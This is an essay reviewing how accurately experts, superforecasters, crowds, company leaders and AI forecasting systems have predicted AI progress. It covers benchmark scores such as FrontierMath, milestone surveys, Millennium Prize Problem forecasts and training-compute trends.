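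In their written reasons, optimistic panellists pointed out that MATH scores had gone from 7% to about 90% in three years and that mathematical answers are easy to check, which makes them good training material. Pessimists thought there was too little high-quality mathematical writing to learn from, or that labs had no commercial reason to care about mathematics. One mathematician doubted that language models would ever excel at complex mathematics. Some panellists expected progress to speed up as scores approached 50%, while others looking at the same curve thought the fastest gains were already over.

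The best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%. The experts' median forecast was about 10 points too low, though the score fell just inside the typical expert's middle range of 23% to 41%. It was well above the public's middle range, which ended at 35%. In October, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* reported a best single-run score of 29%, which was still the record when Murphy and colleagues published their paper on 10 November. If the question had closed then, the experts' median would have been slightly too high.

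The best score rose from 1% in June 2024 to 19% in April 2025. A straight line through those points gives 34% at the end of 2025 and 50% in September 2026. An S-curve through the same points gives 77% and 98% on those dates. The straight line was closer to the actual score at the end of 2025, but the S-curve was much closer by September 2026.

### Two versions of FrontierMath

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) puts the best FrontierMath score at 94% by September 2026, well above the experts' forecast for 2030. However, Epoch AI changed the benchmark between the forecast and that score, so the two may not be directly comparable.

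In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released a corrected version on 12 June. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed five in Tiers 1–3, and corrected 12 and removed seven in Tier 4.

| Version | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
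| Original | 300 problems, best score 40.7% at the end of 2025 | 50 problems, GPT-5 Pro scored 13% |
| Corrected, June 2026 | 295 problems, best score 94% by September 2026 | 43 problems, GPT-6 Astra scored 98% |

Todd does not say which version the 94% refers to, but it is almost certainly the corrected one. On the original, correct answers would have lost marks wherever the official answer was wrong.

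This matters for scoring LEAP, because its rules call for testing models on the problems as they stood in April 2025. A model that solves 94% of the sound problems and gets no credit on the faulty ones would score about 63% if a third of the original problems are faulty, and about 54% if every problem that Epoch AI corrected or removed was faulty. The experts' forecast of 55% for the end of 2027 might therefore be nearly right under the rules, and their 75% for 2030 might be unreachable. Neither result would be a success for the forecasters, because they were trying to predict how much difficult mathematics AI could do and expected far less than it can do already.

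The same arithmetic affects the AI Digest result. If models could earn marks only on sound problems, a score of 40.7% on the original version means they solved around 60% or more of the sound ones. The median forecast of 40% may have been so accurate partly because nobody knew how many problems were broken.

LEAP's FrontierMath question did not include Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems (13%) in one run on the original version. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98%, equivalent to missing one problem on a set this small. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has the solutions to some of the problems, but this does not seem to have given GPT-5 Pro an advantage. Of the eight original Tier 4 problems that GPT-5 Pro solved at least once, five were among the 20 that OpenAI had never received.

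Scores on FrontierMath thus rose from 2% to saturation in less than two years, and forecasters can no longer learn much from it about further progress. Epoch AI has moved on to unsolved mathematics. Its *AI in math* describes a benchmark, launched on 1 September 2026, of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open in August.

### LiveCodeBench Pro

LEAP panellists made a larger error on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. In a survey from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within a few weeks of the survey closing, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Todd gives an even higher figure of 53% by the end of 2025.

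The percentages make this look more dramatic than it was. A reader of the Institute's article pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems. The four leading models at the time of the survey had each solved one, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Together, the earlier models had solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total. A forecast of 14% on this set means about two problems, so one good model can prove it wrong.

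That makes the exact size of the miss less certain, but not its direction. The benchmark's maintainers sometimes replace its problems, so later scores could be lower, but the Institute says the question will resolve at 33% or more. The superforecasters also disagreed considerably around the median, with at least a quarter expecting 60% or more by 2030.

### Todd's comparison of forecasters

In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated progress. He judged that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most, and AI experts less. Leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what these leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months.

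Todd's evidence includes revenue as well as benchmarks. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually rapid progress, projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. LEAP's panellists also underestimated METR's time horizon, and almost nobody foresaw how soon AI would solve famous open problems in mathematics.

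The direction of the errors is convincing because so many separate forecasts were too low. The ranking of the groups is less certain. Todd chose which forecasts to include, and he was a member of the LEAP panel, so he was also grading himself. On FrontierMath, the superforecasters and experts gave similar answers. Across LEAP's first three surveys, the Forecasting Research Institute found no statistically significant difference between the two groups on 69% of the forecasts it compared. Where they differed, superforecasters usually expected less progress. Together, these results fit Todd's ranking but suggest that the gap is modest. The company leaders' statements are often too vague to score in the same way, and if one of them predicts something within six months and it takes 18, the prediction is off by a year.

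One of Todd's comparisons may also use the wrong year. He writes that he joined the panel in August 2025 and forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026. But the first LEAP survey asked about the ends of 2025, 2027 and 2030, and the best score had already reached 29% that August. If his forecast was for the end of 2025, he missed by about 9 points rather than more than 60.

He reports that two results fell outside the intervals in his formal forecasts, both because he predicted much slower progress than occurred. He had been unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also treated gains at the bottom of a benchmark as small, although on an S-curve, moving from 2% to 4% takes about as much improvement as moving from 10% to 20%. The only forecast he thinks may prove too high is $225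 billion in total revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026.

### Why did one group look so much better?

On FrontierMath at the end of 2025, where the two groups' forecasts can be compared directly, the AI Digest respondents who had seen o3's results missed by about as much as the LEAP experts. The AI Digest respondents were about 10 points too high, and the LEAP experts were about 10 points too low. The AI Digest group's overall median looks much more accurate only because it also includes the very low forecasts that people made before those results were announced.

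A longer horizon cannot explain the LEAP experts' error on that question, because they forecast at least five months later than the AI Digest respondents. They had also seen newer models. LEAP showed them a lower starting score, Epoch AI's measurement of 19%, while AI Digest used OpenAI's figure of 24% for o3. That difference accounts for only 5 of the roughly 20 points between the two medians.

Recruitment probably explains some of the rest. AI Digest attracted people who expected rapid progress, while the Forecasting Research Institute sought out prominent experts from several fields. But within the AI Digest group, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than people who expected it later. The forecasting website Metaculus also ran the same FrontierMath question, as *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024). When 15 people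 had answered, their median forecast was 66%, and the actual score was below their 25th percentile. A later Metaculus estimate, from 22 forecasters, was 42.4%.

The starting score seems to matter more. AI Digest respondents were usually within 13 points of the outcome when the starting score was between about 25% and 70%, but they were about 30 points too low on FrontierMath, where the score before o3 was 2%. LEAP's experts also guessed too low on LiveCodeBench Pro, where the leading models had solved one problem in 15, as did the Hypermind crowd in 2021, when the best MATH score was 6.9%. The AI Digest organisers mostly asked about benchmarks on which models were already making progress, and only about the next 12 months, so few respondents had to guess when a model would first do well on something that nearly all models failed.

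The organisers' second survey closed on 25 January 2026. It will be a harder test for forecasters because it covers 2026, when FrontierMath became saturated. The organisers do not appear to have published interim results.

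## How well have particular milestones been dated?

Most of the forecasts discussed so far predicted a score for a given date. Others predict when AI will reach a particular milestone, such as writing a bestselling novel, so they can be off by decades. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has the longest record of such forecasts, from its surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

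### How the AI Impacts surveys work

AI Impacts surveys researchers who have recently published at leading AI conferences. It had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, when 15% of the people it reached took part. All three surveys covered the same 32 tasks, including folding laundry, writing a high-school history essay and proving publishable theorems, and the 2023 survey added seven more.

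Respondents to the survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) estimated when each task would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. Respondents therefore didn't have to guess whether any lab would try, but their answers are harder to grade because a task that nobody has attempted may already be feasible.

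In 2023 each respondent dated four tasks, which gave about 250 answers per task. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would be until a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%.

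The form of the question makes a large difference. When the topic was machines outperforming people at every task, respondents who estimated years put the 50% point 17 years away, and respondents who estimated probabilities put it 34 years away. The calculation matters too. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both fitting the curves and combining them take judgement. For example, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 follow-up of the 2016 respondents, gives 2059 as the original survey's date for a bestselling AI novel. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, gives 2046 for the same survey. (By 2019 the respondents' date had moved to 2034.)

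### The 2016 and 2022 forecasts

Alexander's 2023 article compares the median dates from the first two surveys with what had happened by then. For the 2016 survey, he counted six milestones that came earlier than expected and six that came later, and he judged the experts' overall view of the pace "just right". The breakdown below is based on his lists of dates.

| Status in 2023 | 2016 survey | 2022 survey |
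|---|---|---|
| Reached before the median date | 6 | 9 |
| Reached in the median year | 2 | 0 |
| Reached up to a year late | 3 | 0 |
| Due but not reached | 6 | 0 |
| Not yet due | 15 | 23 |

His six late milestones appear to be the ones that were due but not reached, such as beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds. The grades are uncertain, because transcribing speech as well as a human and reconstructing a scene from video are marked as achieved in the 2016 list but as still unachieved in the 2022 list. If the 2022 list is right, only four of the 2016 milestones came early.

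Equal numbers of milestones arrived early and late, but individual dates could still be inaccurate. The six early milestones all arrived four or five years ahead of forecasts that looked only ten years ahead. All six were among the 15 milestones, out of 32, with a median date of exactly 2026. Many respondents probably chose "ten years" as a round number for anything that sounded hard but possible.

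Alexander similarly suspects that people may always say a moderately hard task is six years away, which would make them look accurate when asked six years before it happens and badly wrong when asked the year before. In 2016, the median forecast for when AI would write a good high-school history essay was 2023, which was exactly right. In 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, it was 2025. In the 2022 survey, 16 of the 32 medians were exactly five years away and another six were exactly ten. The typical milestone's date moved three years later over the six years between the surveys. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in the 2025 journal version of their paper that the dates for 15 of the 18 tasks they compared with 2016 had moved later.

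The 2022 survey's forecasts look very poor, with nine milestones reached earlier than predicted and none later. This is partly because they were scored in 2023. The earliest median date in the survey was 2024, so a milestone could have arrived early but could not yet have been late.

Other evidence against the 2022 forecasts is harder to dismiss. For eight of the nine early milestones, respondents had put the chance of success by that date below 10%. If they had been well calibrated, only about three of the 32 milestones would ever arrive that early. They also gave future dates for things AI had already done. The AI Pluribus had beaten leading professionals at poker in 2019, but the median respondent in 2022 didn't expect AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027. In 2021, AI had also learned to sort unfamiliar objects into groups and to write simple Python programs,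 but the median date for both was 2025.

Respondents did no better on five milestones that ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey than on tasks AI could already do. They expected those five to take between four and ten years. Perhaps some respondents assumed that nobody would ask about a task AI could already do, and concluded that they had misunderstood the question, but that would not explain their errors on the five later milestones. They expected AI to master Angry Birds first, and the order they predicted for the tasks had almost no relationship to the actual order, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2.

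When Alexander scored the 2016 survey in 2023, it was also too early to count what may be the survey's largest error. The median date for AI proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals was 2066, so he had to leave that milestone undecided. AI has since reached it, about 40 years early. The 11 milestones he graded as reached came an average of two years before their median dates. Adding this one raises the average to more than five years.

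### Solving a Millennium Prize Problem

In the 2023 survey, AI researchers expected AI to take 27 years, until 2050, to solve a long-standing mathematical problem like the seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven by 2025. Todd reports that AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024 and found a median date of about 2054. The expected date had apparently moved later during a year of rapid progress, though the two figures may have been calculated differently.

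AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem 21 months after that survey. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up". *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. The researchers' median was therefore about 28 years too late. AI Impacts' definition counts a task as feasible up to a year before a lab completes it, which makes the error slightly larger.

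Even a week beforehand, it would have been hard to foresee that OpenAI would announce a solution. According to the company's account, quoted by Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, OpenAI heard rumours on 1 September that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems and set its agents to work on all the open ones. The agents finished on 5 September, after 88 hours, and checking the proof by computer took another 17. By then, Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had spent almost a year on related problems, also with heavy use of AI.

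Other forecasters expected a solution sooner than the survey respondents did, but few thought it likely within a year or two. Experts and superforecasters on the LEAP panel both gave a median probability of about 20% that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2030. The experts' median for 2040 was 60%, according to Murphy and colleagues. Todd put the probability of a solution by December 2027 at 7%.

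LEAP's rules make these numbers hard to interpret. In the Forecasting Research Institute's interview *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a forecaster who also works on LEAP, notes that the Clay Institute must recognise the solution and that it waits at least two years after publication. Any solution that counted by the end of 2027 would have had to appear by the end of 2025, so he put the chance at 2%. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) confirms that the institute had paid nothing by December 2026. Mayland's forecast will therefore probably score very well, even though AI solved a problem more than a year before the deadline.

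He gave a 40% chance for 2030, twice the panel's median. A proof published as late as 2028 could still count by then, but recognition might take longer than two years, since the institute took seven years to accept the only earlier solution. Some panellists who answered 20% may therefore have thought a proof itself considerably more likely by 2030.

Mayland was more optimistic mainly because Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Later press coverage suggested that he meant Navier–Stokes. A different company solved it first, about two months after the year and a half was up, but Hassabis's estimate was still far better than the survey's. Mayland had to decide whether the estimate was serious or hype, and partly believing it made his forecast more accurate than ignoring it would have.

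Metaculus users were also unsure. In November 2025, the crowd's probability was 38% on isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020), where forecasters only had to judge whether AI would solve one before people did, not when. In mid-2026, the median date for Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) was December 2035, but only 17 people had answered. That question also requires that the AI work independently and that the result be published in a peer-reviewed journal. Alpöge's proof might fail the first condition, and OpenAI's would have to meet the second.

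### AI forecasting systems

The most recent forecasts did no better. According to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the best human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year. He does not quote the question. The forecast was reasonable if the question required a published or officially accepted solution, but if it required only a proof, the forecast was badly wrong with a few months to go. A single miss at 5% could be chance, but Alexander reports that these forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

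The AI forecasters are usually ordinary language models inside a program that guides them through a long research process. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking one, from the company FutureSearch, whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system sent smaller agents to search the web, and after five minutes and $8 it estimated a 7% chance, citing 212 sources. A rival system estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5% to 10%.

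AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions about politics and business. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the election forecaster Nate Silver expected this milestone to take 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen, who was much closer, expected it to take one or two.

This does not show that the systems can predict AI progress. In a tournament that Metaculus ran from January to May 2026, 173 bots answered questions such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Forecasters can look up Tesla's previous quarters, but there was no earlier case of AI solving a Millennium problem. The systems also draw on much the same material as people, so they may share people's mistakes. If they do, agreement between human and AI forecasters is weaker evidence than agreement between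 two independent groups.

### Company leaders and *AI 2027*

People who run AI companies often predict publicly when milestones will be reached. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review on the forum LessWrong, grades this as false "in the relevant sense", because counting lines of code is not a useful measure. Whether he was right also depends largely on whose code he meant, and some people would object to any measure.

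The review also records a forecast from OpenAI that was too cautious. In 2025 the company expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. At least in mathematics, significant discoveries came two years early, and OpenAI made one of them. Anthropic's forecast is much bolder, and its deadline has not passed. The company expects AI to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027.

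OpenAI's plan for an automated "research intern" was a goal and should not be scored as a forecast. The company announced in September 2026 that it had met the goal, but it could assign staff and computing power to the project and decided what counted as an intern. Missing the goal would not have shown that OpenAI had forecast wrongly either, since companies may set targets they think they will probably miss.

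The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is more detailed and easier to check. Todd reports that its authors, who now make up the AI Futures Project, judge that events have moved 70–90% as fast as it described. At that pace, an event the scenario placed two years after publication would happen after 27 to 34 months. The authors should have expected roughly this delay, because the scenario describes the course of events they thought most likely, and their median dates were later. However, they are judging their own work, and a single overall pace hides differences between quantities. Revenue, for example, was well ahead of the scenario, although events overall were behind it.

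### Why tallies of predictions disagree

Unlike most of this record, *2025 in AI predictions* finds that predictions about 2025 mostly overestimated progress. Of the 12 predictions its unnamed author grades, nine expected too much, one expected too little, one was partly right and one was correct. The correct one, from the AI critic Gary Marcus, was that no system would complete more than four of a list of difficult tasks by the end of the year.

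The review acknowledges that people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to be the ones who expect the most from AI. Less obviously, a review of predictions about 2025 leaves out some forecasts that were too slow. A researcher who thought in 2024 that Olympiad gold was ten years away made no prediction about 2025, so the error isn't counted. Alexander's scoring of the 2022 survey after one year had the opposite bias, because only forecasts that were too slow could be proven wrong by then.

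The Millennium problems show how misleading this can be. In 2024 Aidan McLau, an AI researcher, gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve one in 2025. The review correctly marks this as false, but the solution came only about eight months after his deadline. The median forecast from researchers surveyed that December was wrong by 28 years, and the review's tally doesn't include it. Some of the lowest forecasts were also right. In clearthis and Caracoa's *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, Metaculus users put the chance of a solution before July 2025 at 1%, and none came.

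The investor-run State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has a longer record. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months, and the next edition grades them. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. That is a 48% success rate, or 57% with half credit for the partly right ones. The predictions were most accurate on the behaviour of AI companies and least accurate on investment and geopolitics, though those last two categories had only four predictions each.

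Whether 48% is good depends on how likely the events were. The forecasters try to choose unusual events, and they could raise their score by predicting that nothing unusual will happen. They don't attach probabilities, so nobody can tell whether they were overconfident. When they missed, they were more often wrong about timing than direction. In 2023 they predicted that within a year someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model. They marked this as a miss in 2024, but it came true later.

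Cotra's predictions for 2026 avoid some of these problems because she stated the probabilities in advance and scored the whole list. In each of five areas, she named one task that she gave AI about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and a harder one that she gave a 20% chance. If she was well calibrated, AI should do about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. In August, she wrote on Planned Obsolescence that AI had clearly done two of the easier tasks (beating a Pokémon game and solving the hardest Olympiad problem) and probably a third (making a simple visual novel). Of the harder tasks, she judged that AI had arguably done only one, writing a publishable mathematics paper, and that it was nowhere near organising a wedding for 100 guests.

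With more than four months to go, those results fit her probabilities well, but she thought milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. She also warned that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks tend to be easier for AI. A list chosen this way may therefore make progress look faster than it is on work that is harder to define.

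## Has training compute been easier to forecast than benchmark scores?

The tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019 offers the most direct comparison, because the same crowd forecast both benchmark scores and computing power. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had resolved. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) checked each question category for bias.

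### Opposite biases on Metaculus

Across all the questions, the outcome percentiles were spread fairly evenly from 0 to 100. The spread did not differ significantly from a perfectly even one on a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two, so the crowd seemed unbiased.

But two biases offset each other. Benchmark scores rose faster than the crowd expected, while computing power and the number of papers grew more slowly. Economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, were also slightly lower than expected, though the difference could easily be chance. In Prieto's regression on the categories, each of the other three differed significantly from benchmarks.

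This does not show which forecasts were more accurate, because Prieto tested the direction of the errors in each category, not their average size. The biggest misses included questions about compute, benchmarks and economic indicators. When the crowd was too optimistic, it was often far too optimistic. Outcomes fell below the crowd's 10th percentile more often than between its 10th and 50th, whereas if the crowd were well calibrated, they would fall between the 10th and 50th four times as often as below the 10th.

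The forecasts were poor overall. Their average log score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved Metaculus questions about quantities. A flat distribution would score 0. If these are natural logarithms, the crowd typically put about twice as much probability near the true value as a flat distribution would, while Metaculus users normally put almost nine times as much. About 70% of the forecasts beat the flat distribution. Prieto found no sign that the crowd did worse on forecasts about two years ahead than on forecasts less than a year ahead.

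AI questions may not be inherently harder to forecast. In a smaller tournament that Metaculus ran in late 2019 and early 2020, a mix of its best forecasters and AI safety specialists averaged 1.766. However, only 11 of the questions in that tournament were about quantities, and the two sets of questions were different.

A more basic limitation of the tournament is that its hardware questions were not about training compute. Some were about how much performance a dollar would buy on the best graphics chip, and others were about the combined power of the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers. Prieto points out that those machines mostly run numerical simulations and that some of the top ones have no graphics chips, so the crowd could have overestimated the TOP500 even if it was right about AI training.

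### The 2018 trend line

Published trends in training compute are a more relevant test. The best known comes from OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), also known as "AI and Compute". It estimated how many operations developers used to train well-known AI systems since 2012. Where a paper described the model in enough detail, the analysts counted the operations. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, usually assuming that the chips did useful work a third of the time. They aimed to be right within a factor of two or three.

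The compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go-playing system. That is about 18 doublings in five years, or one every 3.4 months.

OpenAI cautioned against being confident that this trend would stop in the short term, though it did not quite forecast that it would continue. The largest runs used hardware that cost only a few million dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware, leaving plenty of room for growth. But OpenAI also expected cost to limit the trend eventually. Within two months, Carey (2018) argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments growing this fast would soon run into spending limits.

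The trend broke almost immediately, as Alex Lyzhov pointed out in 2021 in *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*. It implied that compute for the largest run would double about ten times between 2018 and 2021, a factor of about 1,000, but compute doubled less than once. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had three years earlier. A forecast for 2021 based on the trend would have been too high by a factor of several hundred.

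### Two crowds and opposite errors

Forecasters in 2021 and 2022 had to decide whether rapid growth in training compute would resume, and the Hypermind crowd expected that it would. In one of the contest's two compute questions, on the size of the largest machine-learning experiment, the crowd gave considerable probability to growth at or near OpenAI's rate. At least one experienced participant thought this was too confident because companies could not keep raising their spending so quickly.

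From August 2021 to June 2025, doubling every 3.5 months would have multiplied the compute used in the largest training run by about 9,000. The actual increase was probably several hundredfold, so a forecast based on that rate would have been too high by a factor of ten or more. The crowd also expected China's largest experiment to overtake America's by 2025. As far as anyone outside the labs can tell, it did not come close. The first run known to exceed 10^26 operations was for Grok 3, from the American company xAI. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

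In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament a year later, forecasters made the opposite mistake. The superforecasters' median forecast for spending on compute in the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024 was $35 million, and the experts' was $60 million. Rose Hadshar, working with the tournament's organisers, compared these forecasts with figures from Epoch AI, which estimated that compute for the largest run of 2023 had already cost $60 million.

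The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the first 38 resolved questions gives no outcome for this one, but there are two ways to estimate it. If the $60 million grew 3.5 times a year, Epoch AI's current rate for training costs, it would reach $210 million in 2024. The second estimate uses Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, so most of its training probably took place in 2024. Grok 3 used more than 10^26 operations, which would cost at least about $140 million if an Nvidia H100 chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour.

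The superforecasters were therefore probably too low by a factor of four to six, and the experts by a factor of two to three and a half. At 3.5-fold annual growth, the superforecasters were off by 13 to 17 months and the experts by eight to 12. Both groups made their final forecasts only 26 months before the deadline.

The forecasters gave sensible written reasons, many based on the failure of the earlier trend. One team noted that an experiment on OpenAI's trend line would have cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion in 2021, whereas GPT-3 had cost about $4.6 million. Others said that costs had stayed around $10 million for several years, that Meta and Google were cutting their budgets, or that labs were running out of text to train on. One expected GPT-4 not to be much larger than DeepMind's Chinchilla. A few wondered whether researchers had spent so much earlier just to show off.

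Forecasters who predicted more spending pointed to competition between rich companies and the money AI could make. ChatGPT made that argument much more persuasive, but it came out a month after the forecasts closed.

The longer-range forecasts look worse. Hadshar calculated that the superforecasters' forecasts for 2024 and 2050 imply spending growth of 6–11% a year, and the experts' imply 6–20%. At 11% a year, $35 million becomes only $65 million by 2030. The State of AI Report judges that someone has already spent more than $1 billion on a single model. Discussion also made the experts less accurate on this question, because they lowered their initially much higher 2030 forecasts toward the superforecasters'.

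### Which trend should a forecaster have used?

In early 2022, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) improved on the data in OpenAI's original analysis, covering 123 notable systems instead of 15. It found that training compute had doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and about every six months since. It also identified a separate group of very large models, starting with AlphaGo in late 2015, whose compute doubled about every ten months.

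This helps explain why earlier estimates disagreed so much. A line through ordinary models from 2012 and very large ones from 2017 is steep because it crosses from one group to the other, while a line through only the very large models from 2018 to 2020 is nearly flat. With so few points, one or two systems could change the estimate, and AlphaGo Zero used far more training compute than most of its contemporaries. However, Sevilla and colleagues assigned models to the large group by intuition and justified the choice afterward, and they were not confident that the two groups were distinct.

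We can test these rates against Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 and trained with about 5 × 10^26 operations. At the start of 2022, the trend for very large models was at about 8 × 10^23 operations. The table extends that trend by three and a half years at each published rate.

| Doubling time | Projected for July 2025 | Error | Error in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months (OpenAI, all models) | 4 × 10^27 | 8 times too high | 16 |
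| 5.7 months (Sevilla and colleagues, ordinary models) | 1.3 × 10^26 | 4 times too low | 10 |
| 9.9 months (Sevilla and colleagues, very large models) | 1.5 × 10^25 | 33 times too low | 26 |

(The last column assumes that compute grows fivefold a year. Starting from the single largest model of early 2022 would raise all three projections somewhat.)

The trend for very large models gave the worst projection of the largest run, although it looked the most relevant. Even the fast end of its uncertainty range, a doubling every 7.7 months, gives a projection 14 times too low. Sevilla and colleagues had warned that the apparent slowdown among these models might be noise, since they had only 16 of them. The trend for ordinary models was much closer, but forecasters had no strong reason to prefer it in 2022.

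Like people extrapolating MATH scores, compute forecasters therefore had to choose among several trends that fit the past data. Their errors over three and a half years were no smaller, in months, than the AI Digest respondents' typical errors on benchmarks over one year, which is a respectable result given the longer horizon. They also did much better than Hypermind's forecast for MATH, which was almost three years too slow after only ten months.

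### How an error in the growth rate compounds

Epoch AI's estimate of fivefold annual growth in training compute has a 90% confidence interval of four to six. That sounds precise, but the error grows with every year of the forecast. If the true growth factor is g and the forecaster uses h, then after n years the forecast is wrong by a factor of

(h / g)^n

Starting from 5 × 10^26 operations, fivefold growth for five years gives

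5 × 10^26 × 5^5 ≈ 1.6 × 10^30

Fourfold growth gives a forecast of 5 × 10^29 and sixfold growth gives 3.9 × 10^30, so the two ends of the interval differ by a factor of nearly eight. OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time would give 10^32, about 65 times the central forecast.

The same errors look much smaller when measured in time. If compute really grows fourfold a year, the largest run will reach 1.6 × 10^30 operations ten months later than forecast, and if it grows sixfold, six months earlier. An error of less than a year would be very good for a five-year forecast. Few people could attempt such a forecast for a benchmark, because models may reach its maximum score long before then, whereas compute has no maximum.

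All of this assumes a constant growth rate, which may already have changed. Fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 would have produced a run of 10^27 operations by December 2025 and 2.5 × 10^27 by July 2026. Yet in mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. Either growth has slowed or developers no longer reveal enough for outsiders to notice larger runs. Both possibilities are a problem for forecasters, and it is hard to tell which has happened.

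The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question about training a model with 10^27 operations will test this. The initiative's *Forecasted Questions* reports that in December 2025 the crowd gave an 81% chance that an American organisation would train such a model before June 2027, and a 55% chance that a non-American one would. The 55% figure looks high, given how little of the world's AI compute is in China. If the developer doesn't disclose how much compute it used, the answer will depend on how accurately Epoch AI can estimate it.

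### The biological anchors model

Some forecasters have used compute trends to predict when AI will match human abilities. The most influential attempt was Cotra's "biological anchors" report of 2020. She estimated how much compute it would take to train a system with those abilities, using comparisons such as the computing power of a human brain or all the computation in animal brains over the course of evolution. She then projected the growth of developers' effective compute (the number of operations multiplied by how efficiently the training methods use them) to find when it would reach that amount. The resulting forecasts centred on the 2050s.

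*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a review published in February 2026, compares her inputs with later estimates. It draws on a report card by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data to grade Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model.

| Input | How the forecast compared with later data |
|---|---|
| Growth in spending | Close |
| Fall in the price of computation | Close |
| Longer training runs | Left out |
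| Better algorithms | 30% a year, compared with about 200% |
| Growth in effective compute | 3.6 times a year, compared with 10.7 |

Cotra's inputs on money and hardware held up well. This is impressive because the tournament's forecasters got spending wrong two years later, with more information. Cotra expected companies to raise spending quickly until they approached the limits of their budgets, and some forecasters in the tournament who gave higher numbers cited her reasoning.

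Algorithms account for about three-quarters of the error, measured on a logarithmic scale because the growth rates multiply. The review's numbers imply that Cotra expected physical compute to grow by a factor of about 2.8 a year, compared with an actual factor of about 3.6. For algorithms, she expected a factor of 1.3, and the later estimate is 3.0.

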